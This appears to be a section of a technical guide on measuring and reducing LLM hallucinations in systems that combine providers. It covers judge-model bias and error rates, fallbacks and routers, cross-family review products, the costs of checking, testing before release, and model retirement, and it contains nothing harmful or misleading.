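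FACTS Grounding originally averaged scores from a Gemini, a GPT and a Claude judge. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), uses only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so Gemini and GPT models still have a judge from their own family but Claude models do not. If one of the two judges scored its own family's models 4 points too high, their average scores would rise by 2 points. That is too little to explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 (62.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.2%), but it could reverse the order of models with closer scores.

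The judge's model family matters less when the judge has a reference answer. For short factual questions, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge and gave it the correct answer. They compared it with a panel of Gemini, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and both gave the same ranking of models.

### How well do judges agree with people?

Both versions of FACTS Grounding tested judges against human labels, but they used different test responses. The resulting error rates are for the judges and prompts the researchers chose.

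| Judge | Faulty responses passed | Sound responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 32% | 27% |

In the version 2 test, people judged 252 responses sound and 68 faulty. Gemini agreed with them on 76% of the responses and GPT-5 on 72%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed on 79% but caught no errors. GPT-5 rejected 115 responses, 69 of which people had judged sound.

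Mistakes on this scale make a real improvement look much smaller than it is. Suppose a mitigation turns 10 faulty responses in 100 into sound ones. As the judge, GPT-5 would have passed about 3 of the 10 before and about 7 after, so the measured gain is only 4 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the gain is about 3 points. A researcher who knows a judge's error rates can correct for this, but only if those rates also apply to the model under test.

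Whether a judge's accuracy carries over to a new model family is largely unknown. Neither FACTS paper reports how judges' agreement with people varies with the family that wrote the answer. Verga and colleagues included Mistral models among the models they scored, with no Mistral judge on the panel, but they used the human labels to compare judges rather than to test whether accuracy carried over. No one appears to have chosen a judge and prompt using answers from some families and then measured their error rates on a family left out of that choice.

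Judges may miss more errors from newer models. When Pombal and colleagues grouped code by how often judges misjudged it, the better models' failures were more often in the groups with the most misjudgments. A judge tested on an older model's obvious mistakes may therefore overlook a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, making the stronger model's hallucination rate look lower than it is.

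## How should a system that mixes providers be built and checked?

Developers combine providers in three main ways. A fallback sends requests to a backup model when the usual one is unavailable. A router chooses a model for each request, usually by quality, speed or price. In a checking pipeline, a model from one family reviews the output of a model from another. These arrangements rely on different kinds of transfer, so they need different evidence.

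| Arrangement | What has to transfer | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | The main model's prompt has to work unchanged on the backup (direct transfer), unless the backup has its own | The backup's errors with the exact prompt it will receive |
| Router | Each mitigation has to help every model, after retuning if necessary (method generality) | Every model's errors on the same requests |
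| Checking pipeline | The reviewer has to catch the writer's errors (cross-family help) | Errors left after the review, compared with a review by the writer's own family |

### How a fallback can double the error rate

Outages are common enough to plan for. In June 2025, OpenAI's status page showed 99.80% uptime and Anthropic's showed 99.58%, according to *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don't have to* (Wang, 2025). Anthropic's figure amounts to about three hours of downtime a month.

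Some companies avoid the transfer problem by keeping the same model and changing only who serves it. GitLab's *AI Gateway* runbook explains how to move a feature from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Google's cloud to the same model on Amazon's in about two to five minutes. The code-review system described in Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) changes the model but stays within the same family, falling back from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6. An older model from the same family may still respond differently to a prompt, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did to the medical caution.

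Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, first tries the same model at another vendor and, as a last resort, switches to a similar model from another family, according to *Running a Reliable Service over Unreliable Parts* (Bhatt, 2025). Intercom moved traffic from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's during an OpenAI outage on June 10, 2025.

Suppose a developer tunes an abstention prompt on the main model and never tries it on the backup. These are invented results for 100 requests:

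| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, no prompt | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Main model, its own prompt | 85 | 6 | 9 |
| Backup, no prompt | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Backup, main model's prompt | 87 | 12 | 1 |
| Backup, its own prompt | 84 | 7 | 9 |

The tuned prompt halves the main model's error rate but doesn't lower the backup's, so the system's error rate doubles from 6% to 12% when an outage forces a switch to the backup. Comparing the two models without a prompt would not reveal this risk, because they then do equally well. Tuning a separate prompt for the backup would have kept the error rate during the outage at 7%.

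At 99.58% uptime, a service with 100,000 requests a month would send about 420 of them to the backup, which would get about 50 wrong instead of 25. The developer might never notice, because the error rate for the whole month would rise only from 6% to 6.03%. Many services would accept 25 extra errors in order to answer 420 requests, though one that gives drug doses might do better to show an error message. If the provider retired the main model and the developer simply made the backup the main model, the service would make 6,000 extra errors every month.

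Ordinary monitoring is better at catching slow answers than false ones. Slack's automatic cutoff diverts traffic when a model takes too long to start answering, returns many server errors or exceeds a delay limit. A backup model that quickly returned fluent, false answers would not trigger the cutoff. Slack also watches customer feedback, but users can only complain about errors they notice.

Switching during a conversation adds another problem, because the backup must continue from text another model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that the new model may carry on the old one's formatting habits or fail to override them. Two quantities explained 70% of the variation between pairs of models on one test and 74% on another: how strongly the first model's text affects its successors, and how easily the second model is affected.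 The paper recommends replaying past conversations through the backup before relying on it. A more basic failure is that the history never reaches the backup, which *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests by asking about something the user said before the switch.

### Comparing models behind a router

Slack's router uses the company's own quality metrics to choose a model for each feature, and each feature has a named backup. Slack reports that a wider choice of models improved quality by about 10% on complex reasoning tasks and cut delays by about 67% on short, fast ones. It doesn't define the quality metric or report hallucination rates.

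Error rates from live traffic are misleading when a router sends different questions to each model. Suppose a strong model gets 20% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones wrong, while a weak model gets 35% and 4% wrong. If the router sends every hard question to the strong model and every easy one to the weak model, the strong model looks worse, with an error rate of 20% against 4%. To compare them, the developer has to run both on the same sample of requests. The developer can also use that sample to check whether the expensive model is any better on the questions the router sends it. In Ding's simulation with GPT-4.1, the expensive model was no better on those questions.

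### What checking costs

FINCH-ZK is unusual in having published costs and delays. Goel and colleagues measured them on GPQA-diamond, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the target.

| Setting | Cost per answer | Times the basic cost | Delay | Right, of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | $0.0096 | 1 | 11.1 s | 142 |
| Claude with extended thinking | $0.0165 | 1.7 | 36.6 s | 143 |
| Full checking, standard | $0.3877 | 40.4 | 37.9 s | 150 |
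| Full checking, all sentences judged together | $0.2361 | 24.6 | 48.7 s | 150 |
| Full checking, three samples | $0.1537 | 16.0 | 35.8 s | 138 |
| Full checking, three samples, all sentences judged together | $0.1182 | 12.3 | 39.2 s | Not reported |

Standard checking took 3.4 times as long as a plain answer. Judging all the sentences together cut the cost by 39% with no loss of right answers, but made the wait longer, presumably because the judge's work no longer ran in parallel. Goel and colleagues say the cheapest setting maintains accuracy, but they give no score for it on these questions. Also, three samples with the usual judge did worse than no checking.

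Standard checking cost an extra $0.378 per question and produced eight more right answers, or about $9.40 for each additional right answer. Judging the sentences together lowers that to about $5.60. Such a price could be well worth paying for a legal opinion but far too high for a shopping assistant. Both figures are valid only if the gain of eight wasn't luck.

Checking only the answers that seem uncertain would save money. If a system could identify the most uncertain 10% for free, the average cost per answer would be 0.9 × $0.0096 + 0.1 × $0.3877, or about $0.047. That is 4.9 times the cost of a plain answer, compared with 40.4 times if every answer is checked. But the system has to examine every answer to find that 10%, and the method it uses determines most of the total cost.

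| How the system finds the uncertain 10% | Average cost per answer | Times the basic cost |
|---|---|---|
| A free signal | $0.047 | 4.9 |
| Four more answers from the same model | $0.086 | 8.9 |
| FINCH-ZK's cheapest detector | $0.116 | 12.1 |
| FINCH-ZK's standard detector | $0.353 | 36.7 |

These sums are based on the assumptions that the published costs include the original answer, which makes a difference of a cent at most, and that comparing the four extra answers costs almost nothing. With the standard detector, checking selectively saves only 9%, because detection accounts for about 90% of FINCH-ZK's cost and rewriting for the rest.

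Xue and colleagues' two-stage method also starts with extra answers from the same model, as in the second row. Pesaranghader and Li suggest asking the model how confident it is, a signal that takes even less compute. Both signals can miss confident errors. If a model gets 6 of 100 answers wrong and only 3 of those errors are among the 10 flagged answers, checking the flagged answers perfectly still leaves 3 errors.

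Cloudflare instead matches the amount of checking to the risk of each change. Its program counts the changed lines and files, which costs almost nothing, and sends anything related to security for a full review by at least seven agents. Reviewing a trivial change cost $0.20 on average, and a full review cost $1.68. The overall average was $1.19 because 60% of the reviews were full.

### Products in which one family reviews another

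Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, writes long reports from the web and a customer's own files. In its Critique option, GPT drafts the report, and Claude checks the sources, looks for gaps and revises the draft. Microsoft tested this on the 100 tasks in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark drawn from real requests to the search company Perplexity, with GPT-5.2 grading the reports against a rubric for each task. Compared with Researcher using a single model, Critique raised the score for factual accuracy by 2.58 and for breadth and depth by 3.33, both statistically significant gains, according to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

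The comparison gave Critique a second pass that the single-model version lacked, and Microsoft doesn't report what happens when GPT reviews its own draft. The gain could therefore come from adding a review rather than from using a different model to do it. The judge's preference for text from its own model family is unlikely to explain the gain, because the judge was a GPT model and Claude had revised the final text. If anything, that preference would have hidden part of the gain. If the judge favored fuller reports, though, the measured gain would be too large.

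Critique was still a preview feature in August, when Microsoft (2026) listed its general release for December 2026. The test also predates GPT-6.2, which was added to Copilot on November 20, according to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026).

GitHub has a similar reviewer for programmers, called Rubber Duck. In GitHub's own test on difficult coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, but GitHub doesn't give the size of that gap. On problems that involved at least three files and many steps, the reviewer raised Sonnet's score by 3.8%. Again, the test included no reviewer from Sonnet's own family, and it measured working code rather than false statements. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for sessions run by GPT but published no results for that pairing.

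Uber's test is the most informative about which models to pair. In its code reviewer, uReview, one model writes comments on a programmer's changes and another grades them, partly to remove comments about bugs that don't exist. Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025) compared combinations of models in *uReview*, using code with human-labeled problems. Claude 4 Sonnet as writer and OpenAI's o4-mini-high as grader had the highest F1, 4.5 points above Claude with GPT-4.1. Both graders came from OpenAI, so the difference came from changing the model within a family. The published results don't include Claude grading its own comments.

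In daily use, Uber's engineers marked 75% of the comments as useful. Uber also counts a comment as addressed if five new reviews of the finished code don't repeat it, and 65% passed that test. This measure could overstate how many comments programmers acted on, since an invented complaint that never recurs would count as addressed even if the programmer ignored it. AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a later talk by Uber's engineers puts the figure at 67% but notes that they didn't say how they had evaluated a reported gain in quality.

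### Who receives the data

A second model often means a second company handling the user's text. Before anyone can use Critique, an administrator has to allow Anthropic's models, and Microsoft lists Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Slack's legal, security and compliance teams took part in its move to a second cloud. A fallback needs these approvals in advance because there won't be time to get them during an outage.

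On Amazon's Bedrock, a developer can use a model from one family to check the output of a model from another under a single cloud contract. But one outage can then stop both models.

Licenses can also limit the choice of checker, so a company should read the commercial terms of an open-weight model such as Muse Spark Open before putting it into a product.

### A test before release

Testing should start by recording the exact version, provider, prompt and settings for every model in the system, including the judge. *RLM-Cascade* (2026) describes a system that runs its drafting and verifying models on different clouds and keeps their versions fixed so that quality doesn't drift unnoticed.

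Next, the developer should take a random sample of several hundred requests from the system's own traffic. People who know the subject then write down what a correct answer to each must contain. If the sample contained only requests the main model had previously gotten wrong, that model would do badly by design, and any other model would look better than it is.

A test set built from one model's mistakes would also miss many of the backup model's. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) tested 200 prompts designed to make Mistral 7B hallucinate on four other models. Only 20 prompts reached the paper's threshold for severe hallucination on all five models, and 33 reached it on just one. The counts are inexact because a small Llama model scored all the answers. Still, a developer who wants difficult cases should collect them separately for each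 model.

Every model then answers the same requests with and without each mitigation. Testing two models under three prompt conditions (none, the main model's and the backup's), with documents switched on and off, takes 12 runs, or 4,800 answers for 400 requests. The developer should count right, wrong and declined answers separately.

A model can judge most of these answers, but people should label a sample from each family, because a judge may miss more errors in one family's writing than in another's. The hand labels give the judge's catch rate (the share of faulty answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers it flags). The developer can then correct its results:

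true share of faulty answers = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of the answers from each of two models, so their uncorrected scores are tied. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 10% of each model's correct answers. If it catches 70% of the first model's faulty answers, that model's true error rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17%. If it catches only 50% of the second model's, the rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25%.

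The developer should set the rule for release before seeing the results. It might require at least 80% right answers and a 95% confidence interval for wrong answers that stays below 10%. With 400 requests, the backup in the earlier example would pass with its own prompt, since 28 wrong answers give an interval of about 5% to 9.9%. It would fail with the main model's prompt. A test with 100 requests would be too small, because 6 wrong answers would give an interval of about 3% to 12%.

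A system that passes can still fail on requests the sample didn't cover, which is a reason to release it gradually. Uber introduced uReview one team or one type of check at a time and decided at each stage whether to continue. Slack first sends a new model a small share of traffic and can switch back within seconds.

The developer should also disable each provider in turn and see what users receive. In *RLM-Cascade*, if the verifying model fails, the system returns the unchecked draft. That may be the right choice, but the developer should make it deliberately and perhaps label the answer as unchecked.

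A pipeline that needs both providers is also less reliable than either one alone. If outages were independent, at the uptimes Wang found, at least one provider would be down for about four and a half hours a month. Both would be down together for only about 22 seconds, which is why a fallback helps so much. Bhatt warns that vendors sometimes depend on each other, so the real overlap is probably longer.

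### When a provider changes or retires a model

*AI Assurance* (2026) says that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, and it advises treating each replacement as a new release of the product. At that pace, a system with a main model, a backup and a judge would have to replace one of them every four to six months on average. The developer has to retest each call that uses the new model, and a single question may involve separate calls for checking safety, working out what the user wants, rewriting the search query, answering and formatting.

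Sending risky requests to the old version of a model doesn't avoid this work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that predict which correct answers will become wrong after an update. In one Qwen update, using the new model's confidence caught 40.0% of these answers, more than using a signal that compared the two versions. In a Gemma update, using confidence caught none, while using the comparison caught 29.4%. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model gave a clear gain in only one of three updates, and this option ends when the provider retires the old model.

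Providers may make some changes without announcing them. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider had changed something, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could explain a single failure. To distinguish between the two, a developer can rerun a fixed set of requests every week, repeating each request several times, and investigate only when the failure rate moves outside its usual range.

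Developers may also want to change models before they have to. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that Uber can run any model through one interface on a benchmark of real code changes with known bugs. Uber scores each setup on accuracy, cost, delay, timeouts and unhelpful comments. According to Medisetty, the best choice shifts every few weeks, and switching models improved the F1 of uReview, Uber's code review tool, while greatly reducing its cost.
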